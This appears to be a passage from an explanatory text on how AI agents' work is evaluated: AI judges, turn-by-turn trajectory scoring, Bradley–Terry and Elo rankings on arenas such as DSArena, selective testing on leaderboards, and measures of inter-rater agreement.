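The agents' working conditions have improved a lot since 2025, when a deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, with a ceiling of $30. For the July 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, access to over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate "critic" agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The automation rate therefore rose because of both better models and better set-ups,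 and the published figures don't separate the two.

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety also tried to replace human raters with an AI judge. Mazeika and colleagues had ruled out automatic grading in 2025 because judging often requires complex computer use and learning on the job. The new judge opened the files in real applications, and the Center adjusted it to match the human pass rate on older agents. On GPT-5.5, which was not used in that adjustment, the judge passed 17.9% of deliverables, nearly three times the human raters' 6.25%. Scale AI's commercial interest is a reason for an outside team to repeat the test, but the error is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

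These percentages do not measure the share of remote work that agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already complete many such projects, which lowers the automation rate. They also left out work that requires a team or client contact, which probably raises it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions.

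### Marking a trajectory turn by turn

A verdict on the deliverable gives a developer little idea of where the agent went wrong. For that, somebody has to mark the trajectory, as people do on BrowserArena, a platform for comparing agents that browse the web. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, developed the method in most detail. They score every turn, meaning one round of thought, action and result, on 320 tasks in eight fields, such as law, finance and travel. Each turn receives four scores between 0 and 1, on scales with five anchored levels:

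- goal alignment (g): whether the agent is working towards the right sub-goal
- efficiency (e): whether it avoids redundant steps
- information use (i): whether it draws on the evidence it has
- verification (v): whether it checks a result before relying on it

The score for the turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the score for the trajectory is the average over all turns. Since g multiplies everything else, a turn with a goal alignment of 0 earns nothing, however efficient it was. In the bicycle-shop example, the turn in which the agent dropped eleven days of missing sales might get g = 1 and e = 1. It might get only i = 0.5, because the agent ignored the dates of the promotions, and v = 0, because it never checked how the omission affected the results. The turn would score 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6.

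As with rubric points, an average can hide a serious error. If 39 turns score 0.9 and one fatal turn scores 0, the trajectory still averages 0.88, so Wu and colleagues keep each turn's score. They also grade the outcome separately.

In one run, an agent earned a perfect score for the outcome but only 0.38 for the process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before stumbling on the answer. Wu and colleagues call this a lucky pass. They count a run as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 for the outcome and 0.60 for the process. Whether the process threshold is fair depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A user with the right answer has little reason to care about eight wasted turns, but a developer wants to know if the agent would find the answer again. Wu and colleagues also test for luck more directly by repeating tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once in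 three attempts on 76.4% of the tasks that involved no images or video, but in all three attempts on only 46.7%.

People did only a small part of this marking. Experts wrote the criteria for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 used these as a pattern for the rest, which people then reviewed. The same model scored the trajectories because people would have had to give too many scores. The study covers more than 16,000 runs, and if each had only ten turns, raters would have had to give 640,000 scores.

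The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.912 with averaged human judgements (the maximum is 1). But the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the 21 models tested, and it ranked first for succeeding in all three attempts on tasks without images or video. Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same trajectories and found an average correlation of 0.81 between them. This agreement is reassuring about the criteria, but it doesn't rule out a small bonus for the judge's own work, because two sets of scores can correlate closely even if one consistently favours a particular agent.

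The four scores also correlate with one another, at 0.49 to 0.67. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent on the right track will tend to use its evidence well, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. An AI judge gave the scores, so they are weak evidence about human raters.

Human raters also struggle with long trajectories. By turn 90, a rater has to remember what the agent learned on turn 6, and their attention has probably faded. Splitting the trajectory among several raters gives each one less work but removes context. Someone who starts at turn 30 of the sales analysis won't know that eleven days are missing. Researchers can measure the effect of fatigue by planting the same error at different points in otherwise sound trajectories. If raters catch it on turn 10 but miss it on turn 90, the trajectory is too long to rate in one sitting.

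Knowing how the task ended can also distort raters' scores, because a reckless shortcut looks clever once it has worked. Raters should therefore score the agent's turns before they see the outcome, or have someone else score the outcome.

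## How votes between agents become a ranking

Two raters who disagree on whether a sales report deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it is better than another report. Comparing reports doesn't require a fixed idea of what a 4 looks like, so a harsh rater can make the same choice as a lenient one. But a comparison doesn't show how good either report is, and researchers need a statistical model to turn thousands of choices into one ranking.

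### Ranking simulated characters

In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether a memory system made simulated characters in a virtual town more believable. They interviewed the characters after two simulated days and collected answers from five versions of each one. The complete version stored observations, planned ahead and reflected (drew general conclusions from its experiences). Three versions lacked some or all of these abilities. For the fifth, a crowdworker watched a replay of the character's life and answered in its voice.

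The 100 raters, all from Prolific, each watched a replay of one character's life and could read its memories. They then saw every version's answers to five questions and ranked the versions from most to least believable.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete memory system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

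The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players. TrueSkill assumes that each version has a fixed skill, that its performance varies from one occasion to the next, and that the better performance gets the higher rank. It estimates each version's skill and reports the uncertainty of that estimate as a standard deviation, here about 0.7.

Park and colleagues measure the gap between the best and worst versions in these standard deviations and report an effect of eight. The standard deviations measure uncertainty about the ratings and shrink as more raters take part, so the same difference in believability would look larger in a bigger study. With TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that a rater would place the complete version above the worst one about 93% of the time, and above the one without reflection about 69% of the time. These differences are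 large, but much less extreme than "eight standard deviations" suggests. A separate test on the raw ranks found significant differences between all pairs except the bottom two.

The complete version ranked first but still made things up, as when one character said that a neighbour called Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Park and colleagues found this error by reading the answers, since the ranks could not show it. The complete version's win over the crowdworkers is also weak evidence about human ability in general, because the study used them only as a check on basic competence.

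A ranking of five versions contains ten pairwise comparisons (5 × 4 / 2), so 100 raters supplied 1,000 of them. This is efficient for short interview answers. Ranking five nine-page sales reports would be much harder, and evaluators of agents usually ask raters to choose between only two outputs.

### What a comparison leaves out

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch and evaluated the games by both comparison and scoring. They describe the look of a game's 3D world as "easier to compare than to rate", so an AI judge compared recordings of two games side by side. For playability, the judge rated one moment at a time on a five-level scale. A judge can answer a narrow question, such as whether a character responds promptly to a key press, without seeing another game.

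People then played pairs of games and voted without knowing which agent had built which. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had tied in tests of whether the games followed their specifications, but Astra's preference score was more than twice as high, so the votes reflected a difference that mattered to players and that the tests did not measure. Even the best agent earned only 64.7 points out of 100 on the tests. Votes alone could not have shown this, because a poor game can still win against a worse one.

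Some platforms let voters choose "both are bad". In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to compare answers from language models that AI agents had trained, and 129 of the 1,291 valid votes in the first round were "both are bad". The ranking counts such a vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two excellent answers. Anyone publishing a ranking like this should also publish the share of "both are bad" votes.

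### The Bradley–Terry model

Most rankings of agents from pairwise votes use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that the agent's chance of winning is its share of the two agents' combined strength:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An agent with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Writing each strength as sᵢ = exp(bᵢ) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(bᵢ) gives the usual form:

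P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

Only the difference between the two values of b matters. Adding 5 to every agent's b would change no prediction.

The odds of i beating j are exp(bᵢ − bⱼ), so odds multiply along a chain. If agent A beats B at 3 to 2, and B beats C at 4 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1, even if no one has compared A with C. This lets researchers rank many agents without collecting votes on every pair, but it is a strong assumption. No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, which might happen if each agent is good at something different.

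To estimate the strengths, researchers look for the values that make the observed votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of votes for i over j, the logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, is

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j)

summed over all ordered pairs. At its maximum, each agent's expected number of wins under the model equals the number it actually won:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

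where nᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j. A computer can find the solution in a few steps.

For publication, researchers usually convert the strengths to a scale borrowed from chess:

rating = centre + (400 / ln 10) × b

where the values of b average zero. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The centre is arbitrary, commonly 1000 or 1500.

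### An example with three agents

Suppose users compare sales reports by three agents, A, B and C. A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 160 of 200, and A and C are never compared. A has won 60% of its votes and B has won 67%, but A should rank higher because it beat B directly, and B's win rate is higher only because most of its votes were against C, the weakest agent. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the opponents and gives A 1627 points, B 1557 and C 1316, with the average set at 1500.

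Now A and C meet 50 times. The model expects A to win about 43 of these votes, but it wins only 35. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the new fit is a compromise:

| Matchup | Votes | Share won by the first agent | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| B against C | 200 | 80% | 77% |
| A against C | 50 | 70% | 81% |

The ratings are now 1593, 1560 and 1347. A's lead over B has fallen from 70 points to 33, although no new votes compared the two. If gaps between the last two columns remain large as votes accumulate, describing each agent by a single strength is too simple.

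### Unbeaten agents, ties and the meaning of zero

The calculation fails if an agent has never lost, because a higher estimate of its strength always fits the votes slightly better, so there is no best estimate. More generally, chains of wins and chains of losses must connect every agent to every other, as Kovuru and Jannu (2026) state in *CoArena*. Both work for the company that makes CoArena, a platform for comparing agents that operate computers. Their numbers are illustrative, but their account of the statistics is standard.

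The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, (λ/2) Σ bᵢ², from the log-likelihood, which pulls extreme strengths back towards the average. When votes are few, λ can matter a great deal. If an agent has won all ten of its votes against an opponent whose strength is fixed at zero, it leads by about 370 points with λ = 0.5, the value used for DSArena, and by about 1,260 with λ = 0.001, the value Kovuru and Jannu use. Nearly all of that difference comes from the penalty, so it is sensible to withhold a new agent's rating at first, as Kovuru and Jannu do until it has 30 votes.

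A penalty also produces numbers for two groups of agents that have never met, but the gap between the groups would be meaningless.

Whoever computes the ratings must also decide how to count ties. Suppose A gets 40 votes, B gets 20, and 40 voters call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each agent gives A a 60–40 result and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A odds of 2 to 1 and a lead of 120 points. Counting half-wins is the common method, though some versions of the model have an extra parameter for how often ties occur. Readers need to know which method a leaderboard uses before they convert its ratings into chances of winning.

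Because the centre is arbitrary, ratings from separate rounds of voting are not comparable unless something connects the rounds, such as an agent that appears in both. If every agent improved equally, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same. Huang and colleagues therefore included NVIDIA's own version of the model in both of their rounds. After adjustment for answer length and formatting, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below. Its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's model rose from 23% to 45%.

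The chess system behind the scale, Elo, works somewhat differently. It updates the two players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. An agent rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.36 against one rated 1600, so with K = 20 it gains 12.8 points if it wins. Kovuru and Jannu show that each update is a small step towards the Bradley–Terry solution. Elo is fast, but its ratings depend on the order of the votes. Chatbot Arena, the best-known platform for ranking language models by votes, started with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry.

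### DSArena's leaderboard

DSArena applies this method to whole data analyses. Its leaderboard is based on 2,038 votes from 779 users, and all 66 possible pairs of its 12 models were compared. Users could not declare a tie.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Comparisons | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1858 | 1813–1913 | 366 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1725 | 1683–1768 | 551 | 78.6% |
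| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1640 | 1571–1713 | 147 | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1604 | 1537–1683 | 102 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1481 | 1448–1519 | 476 | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1465 | 1395–1528 | 106 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 1463 | 1401–1525 | 127 | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1438 | 1404–1473 | 465 | 43.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1411 | 1373–1444 | 449 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1400 | 1361–1434 | 463 | 38.9% |
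| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1350 | 1312–1386 | 527 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1164 | 1107–1213 | 297 | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points. Its odds of winning a vote between the two are 10^(133.1/400), or about 2.15 to 1, so its chance of winning is 2.15/3.15, or 68%. Users would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis nearly a third of the time. Opus 5's overall share of wins is higher, at 88.5%, because it includes votes against much weaker models.

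All 12 models run in the same software, LAMBDA, so the ranking mainly compares models, not finished agent products. However, their reasoning levels differed, with last-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low and the three GPT-5.6 models set to high. Sun and colleagues admitted only models that could reliably complete analyses in LAMBDA, so even the last-placed model had passed a basic test.

In each comparison, the user selects one of the two models and the platform supplies the other. Users don't know which analysis came from the model they picked, but their choice can still distort the ranking. People may give a model the kind of task they already know it handles well, and the votes would then overstate its general ability. Users who picked a favourite may also try to recognise its style. Comparing each model's results when users picked it with its results when the platform picked it would show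 how serious the problem is. CoArena avoids the problem by selecting agents without using anything the user supplies.

Users sometimes stop a slow agent after the other agent has finished. If a platform leaves these cases out of its votes, it omits losses that the slow agent would probably have suffered. On DSArena, 80.6% of such stops came within ten minutes.

### How certain the ratings are

The intervals in the table come from a bootstrap. Sun and colleagues drew 2,038 votes at random, with replacement, from the original 2,038, so some votes appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted the model to this new set, repeated the process 500 times, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For the gap between the top two models, the range is 72.5 to 195.6 points, which corresponds to a 60% to 76% chance that the first beats the second.

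This procedure treats every vote as independent, but one user's votes may have a lot in common. A user who loves charts will tend to reward the same models again and again. If each user casts m votes, and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same user, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 votes per user and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, so the true interval would be about 2.2 times (√4.8) as wide as the calculated one. DSArena's users cast 2.6 votes each on average, which would widen the intervals by about 15% at the same correlation. The increase would be greater if a few users cast a large share of the votes.

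Researchers can correct this by resampling users instead of votes, keeping each user's votes together. Kovuru and Jannu use a formula that serves the same purpose, and publish an interval only when there are more voters than agents. The correction is unlikely to change DSArena's top place, because the interval for the gap would stay just above zero even if it were twice as wide. The order of the three models between 1463 and 1481 points, however, is little better than a guess.

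Treating two agents as equal whenever their intervals overlap is too cautious. In Kovuru and Jannu's invented example, the top agent's interval (1073 to 1206) overlaps the next one's (988 to 1111), yet the top agent comes first in 97.3% of simulated rankings. The direct way to compare two agents is to compute an interval for the difference between their ratings.

### From chat replies to agents' work

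An arena is a platform where users submit tasks, see two anonymous systems attempt them, and vote. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, compared replies to chat messages. Sun and colleagues describe how others extended the format to code suggestions inside programmers' editors (Copilot Arena), answers based on scientific literature (SciArena), and entire analyses (DSArena). Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also moved towards agents. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new system for comparing web development in November 2025 and a leaderboard for complete web applications in July 2026.

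Voting becomes more demanding as the work gets longer. A chat reply takes seconds to produce and perhaps a minute to read. An analysis on DSArena takes 12 minutes on average, and a typical game in 3D GameDev Arena takes an agent between 2.6 and 7.9 hours. Each vote also requires the arena to run two agents and the user to examine two pieces of work, though the user needs only one.

This may be why Arena's leaderboard for general agents, launched in June 2026, doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena instead assigns a random model to each session and scores it on signals from the session. The original version used five: whether users marked a task as successful, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent acted on corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the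 average for an even mix of all models. If users marked 70% of tasks as successful with one model and 62% with the mix, that model would score +8 points. The overall ranking is based on the average of these scores.

Random assignment stops users from choosing a favourite, and the method can draw on ordinary use of a platform that handled 160,480 tasks in one week. But its results depend on how Arena interprets people's behaviour, and Arena has already had to fix some of the definitions. The score for acting on corrections originally covered only what happened after a user complained, so a model got no credit for being right the first time and had more chances to pass if it made many mistakes. Arena changed this in September 2026 and made a similar change to the score for failed commands in October. Pairwise votes have their own biases, but voters state their preferences directly.

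### Selective testing

All of these calculations assume that the published ratings are a fair sample of the results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's were not. They examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model anonymously and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. As the paper discloses, eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

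Even if all the versions are equally good, their measured ratings differ by chance, and the highest one is too high on average:

E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[Rₖ]

Suppose 27 identical models each have a true rating of 1200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 1220.

Singh, Nan and colleagues tried this on the real platform by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The size of the effect for a company like Meta is less clear, because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

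The platform, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two ratings for the identical models had overlapping intervals.

LMArena's estimate is plausible for identical models. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is at least 6 points, and the best of 50 measurements would be about 14 points too high. The overlapping intervals show that the 17-point difference could be chance, which nobody disputes, but they don't address the criticism that a company can keep the lucky result and discard the unlucky one. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company that tests many will often find one that voters truly prefer. LMArena considers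 this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the leaderboard may then compare one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt.

The entry sometimes differed from the model released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised "to optimize for human preference".

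The paper also criticised unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, which companies can use for training. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but not a reason to think there would be no gain.

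Removing models affects the ranking more directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the platform listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on old prompts and opponents. If too many models disappear, few votes connect old ratings with new ones.

The platform has adopted some of the paper's recommendations. In September 2025 it began to mark ratings from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough votes had arrived after the model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, commits it to publishing a list of retired models and requires companies to confirm that a model tested before release is identical to the public version. The platform still shows some models more often than others, but reweights the votes to prevent this from biasing the ratings.

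Arena has also improved the filtering and analysis of votes. Since September 2025 it has removed users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the reply on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model:

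P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ + c)))

where c is the estimated advantage that i has from its position or its company. Without this term, the model would mistake the advantage for strength.

The paper's main demand was that companies should not be able to hide results, and the platform has not met it. Under the platform's 2026 policy, companies may still test several versions anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its rating is final. New votes after release can correct a rating that was high by luck, but the public can't see how many versions a company tried.

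## How far raters agree

On an arena like DSArena, each user judges two analyses of their own data and nobody else judges the same pair, so researchers can't tell from the votes whether another person would have made the same choice. When several raters judge the same items, researchers can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how far beyond chance, the raters give the same judgement.

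High agreement means that a result doesn't depend much on which rater judged it, but the result may still be wrong. If three raters judge the bicycle shops' sales report and none of them opens the data file, all three may pass the report without noticing the eleven missing days. Low agreement may mean that a rater made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong total. But raters may also disagree because they have different needs. If one wants a two-page summary and another wants a full analysis, both can be right about which report they would use.

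Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Experts applying MKA's rubrics gave the same mark 99.8% of the time because the criteria specified exact values, whereas experts comparing whole deliverables for GDPval agreed 71% of the time.

### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. Suppose two raters, A and B, each pass or fail the same 100 sales reports:

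| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 5 |
| A fails | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 80 reports, but they would have agreed on some of these by luck. A passed 50% of the reports and B passed 60%. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have passed a report 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and both would have failed it 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Chance alone would therefore produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

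κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A negative value would mean less agreement than chance.

Cohen's kappa in this form compares two raters and treats all disagreements alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items, and lets researchers decide how serious each disagreement is:

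α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. Suppose two raters score four reports 1 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 5, and 2 and 2. If disagreement is measured by squared difference, D_o is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and D_e is 3.29, so α is 0.85. If every mismatch counted equally, α would be 0.42. Anyone reporting α should therefore state which measure of disagreement they used.

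### When almost everything gets the same verdict

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all items pass or nearly all fail. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, tested shopping agents that had to put together a basket of products within a budget and choose the best coupons. Two people independently checked 30 of one agent's responses against lists of criteria:

| What the raters checked | Checks | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
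|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the basket met the request | 436 | 97.5% | 0.34 |
| Quality of the written response | 150 | 96.0% | 0.23 |
| Accuracy of the stated prices and discounts | 114 | 100% | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues explain that the first two kappas are low because most of the verdicts were passes. The published figures imply that, in the basket checks, the two raters agreed on a failure about three times, disagreed 11 times and both passed everything else. Two people who each fail about 2% of items at random will agree 96.2% of the time, so the raters' 97.5% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

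The raters agreed very well about passes and poorly about failures. A simple way to show this is to calculate agreement on failures separately:

2a / (2a + d)

where a is the number of items that both raters failed and d is the number on which they disagreed. For the basket checks this comes to 6/17, or 35%, while the same calculation for passes gives 99%. These two figures are more informative than a single kappa, which is also fragile when failures are rare. If both raters had failed just two of the 11 disputed checks, kappa would have risen from 0.34 to 0.52.

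On the checks of written responses, the two raters agreed 96% of the time but missed most of what an expert later judged to be failures. Together they marked failures on about seven of the 150 checks. The expert then reviewed every disagreement and some other flagged decisions, and the final reference contained 19 failures, at least 12 of which both raters had passed. The expert may simply have been stricter.

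The Remote Labor Index had the opposite imbalance, because almost everything failed. Mazeika and colleagues reported 94.4% agreement on whether an agent's deliverable passed, at a time when the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Suppose each rater passed 4% of deliverables. Chance agreement would then be 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3%, and kappa would be

(0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.27

The 4% pass rate is an assumption, and kappa is very sensitive to it. Kappa would be 0.04 if raters passed 3% of deliverables and 0.41 if they passed 5%. The true rate can't be much lower than 3%. Every disagreement between two raters includes one pass, so 5.6% disagreement requires an average pass rate of at least 2.8%.

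This doesn't overturn the benchmark's main result, because the raters agreed that nearly all of the work was unacceptable, and Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that passed. But 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that raters could agree on which few deliverables deserved to pass.

In Scale Labs' ranking, the top two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each automate about 21% of the projects. If raters passed 20% of deliverables, chance agreement would be 68%. Raw agreement could then fall to 85% and kappa would still be 0.53, about twice the earlier estimate. The fall in agreement that Mazeika and colleagues expected would therefore not by itself show that the raters were doing worse.

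When the same raters compared two agents, they could prefer either deliverable or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, much less often than on pass or fail. But random answers spread evenly over three options would agree 33% of the time, so the equivalent of kappa is about 0.35, slightly higher than the estimate for pass or fail. Raters chose opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 22% for random answers. Nearly all the other disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and raters on BrowserArena also agreed more often once ties were dropped.

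### The DevAI panel

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) recorded raters' judgements before and after they discussed them. The paper introduced DevAI, a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task was to write a script that hides text in images. Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All three ran on GPT-4o, so their results are now only of historical interest, but the difficulties the raters had are still relevant.

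Three experts each made 1,095 decisions, judging whether each agent had met each requirement. They could inspect the agents' files, code and trajectories. They discussed basic standards beforehand but received few instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the bias of a typical human evaluation. This first round took about 58 hours of work in total.

Any two of the experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the agent. Sometimes one had missed a crucial detail, such as an error message that revealed a small but serious bug. In other cases they had interpreted an ambiguous requirement differently. The experts then spent another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed on every requirement.

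Zhuge and colleagues compared the first-round verdicts with this consensus. The experts appear under their code names:

| Share of verdicts that differed from the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 38bb | 7.4% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Expert 231a | 7.9% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Expert cn9o | 16.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Majority of the three | 4.9% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Expert cn9o differed from the consensus on 23.77% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, but the majority vote of the three experts in the first round differed on only 6.01%. An evaluation that relied on cn9o alone would have been much less accurate, and nobody could have known this without the other two experts.

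The comparison somewhat favours the majority, because the same three people produced the consensus. A debate that starts two against one will often end with the view of the two, whether or not they are right. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus probably still contains errors.

The agreement figures for MetaGPT are also inflated, because the consensus was that MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements when each was considered separately. A rater who marked every requirement as unmet without looking would have matched the consensus 78% of the time, not far below cn9o's 83%.

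To reduce errors, Zhuge and colleagues recommend either a debate after the first round or a majority vote among more than five experts. They prefer the debate because experts are expensive. In their study, the debate took about half as many hours as three more experts would have needed.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Majority voting works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is

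0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

or 89.6%. With five such raters it would be 94.2%. Voting helps only if raters are right more often than wrong. Three raters who are each right 40% of the time are right just 35% of the time as a majority.

The DevAI results allow a rough check of whether real raters make independent mistakes. If they did, the experts' individual rates of disagreement with the consensus on GPT-Pilot imply that their majority vote would differ from it 5.7% of the time, close to the actual 6.0%. For MetaGPT the predicted rate is 2.9% and the actual rate is 4.9%, which suggests that two experts sometimes made the same mistake. A mistake that all three made would probably not appear in these figures, since nobody would have argued against it in the debate.

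Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose one deliverable in ten has a flaw that every rater misses, such as the bathroom picture that did not come from the 3D model. The raters make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three raters is then right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all their errors were independent, and adding raters cannot raise the accuracy above 90%.

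The raters also agree with one another more often than before, 82% of the time instead of 68%, because they all give the same wrong verdict on the deliverables that fool them all. Their accuracy has fallen, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement would draw the wrong conclusion about which panel was better.

Adding more raters with the same training, tools and time limit does little to reduce shared errors. Giving one rater a different job, such as opening every source file, or recruiting someone with different expertise would help more. Researchers can also plant known errors in some deliverables and count how often the whole panel misses them.

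### Disagreement as noise or information

Researchers who use majority voting assume that there is a right answer and that disagreement makes it harder to find. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that AI evaluation has relied on this assumption for too long. Most researchers collect one to five judgements per item and look for a single correct answer, which discards the range of opinion. The alternative is to publish every rater's judgement and treat disagreement as part of the result.

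Reducing ratings to a majority verdict can discard important information. If six of ten shop owners prefer a short sales report and four prefer a long one, the verdict is the same as if all ten preferred the short one. A developer who saw only that verdict might make every report short and disappoint the 40% of customers who prefer a long one.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that raters usually disagree because they have different perspectives or the item is ambiguous, rather than because of random error. However, much of the work on this question concerns whether short texts are toxic or offensive, which raters judge partly by their values and experience. Raters of an agent's work also have to find wrong totals, broken code and missing files, and different perspectives do not explain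 a disagreement about a fact such as whether a file opens.

Raters on the DevAI panel disagreed both because they made mistakes and because they had different preferences, and a debate can help to separate the two. An expert who missed an error message will usually change their verdict when someone points it out, but a shop owner who likes short reports has no reason to change theirs because someone else likes long ones. Debate is an imperfect test, because people sometimes give in to a confident colleague. Researchers can also ask raters to judge some of the same work again a few weeks later. If a rater often contradicts their own earlier verdicts, at least some of the disagreement is noise.

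It is therefore sensible to settle factual disputes with evidence, or with a majority vote where checking is too expensive, and to report the full split of answers on questions of preference. This is easier if researchers ask about facts and preferences separately, because a single "overall quality" score mixes the two irreversibly.

### More tasks or more raters per task

An evaluator who can afford 600 judgements could have raters judge 600 tasks once each, or 200 tasks three times each. If the aim is to estimate an agent's average score, the expected squared error from chance is

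τ²/N + σ²/(NK)

where N is the number of tasks, K is the number of raters per task, τ is the spread of the agent's true quality from task to task, and σ is the spread of raters' scores for the same work. With a fixed budget of N × K judgements, the second term stays the same and the first grows with K, so one rater per task is best. If τ and σ are both 1, the typical error is 0.058 points for 600 tasks with one rater, 0.082 for 200 tasks with three, and 0.135 for 60 tasks with ten.

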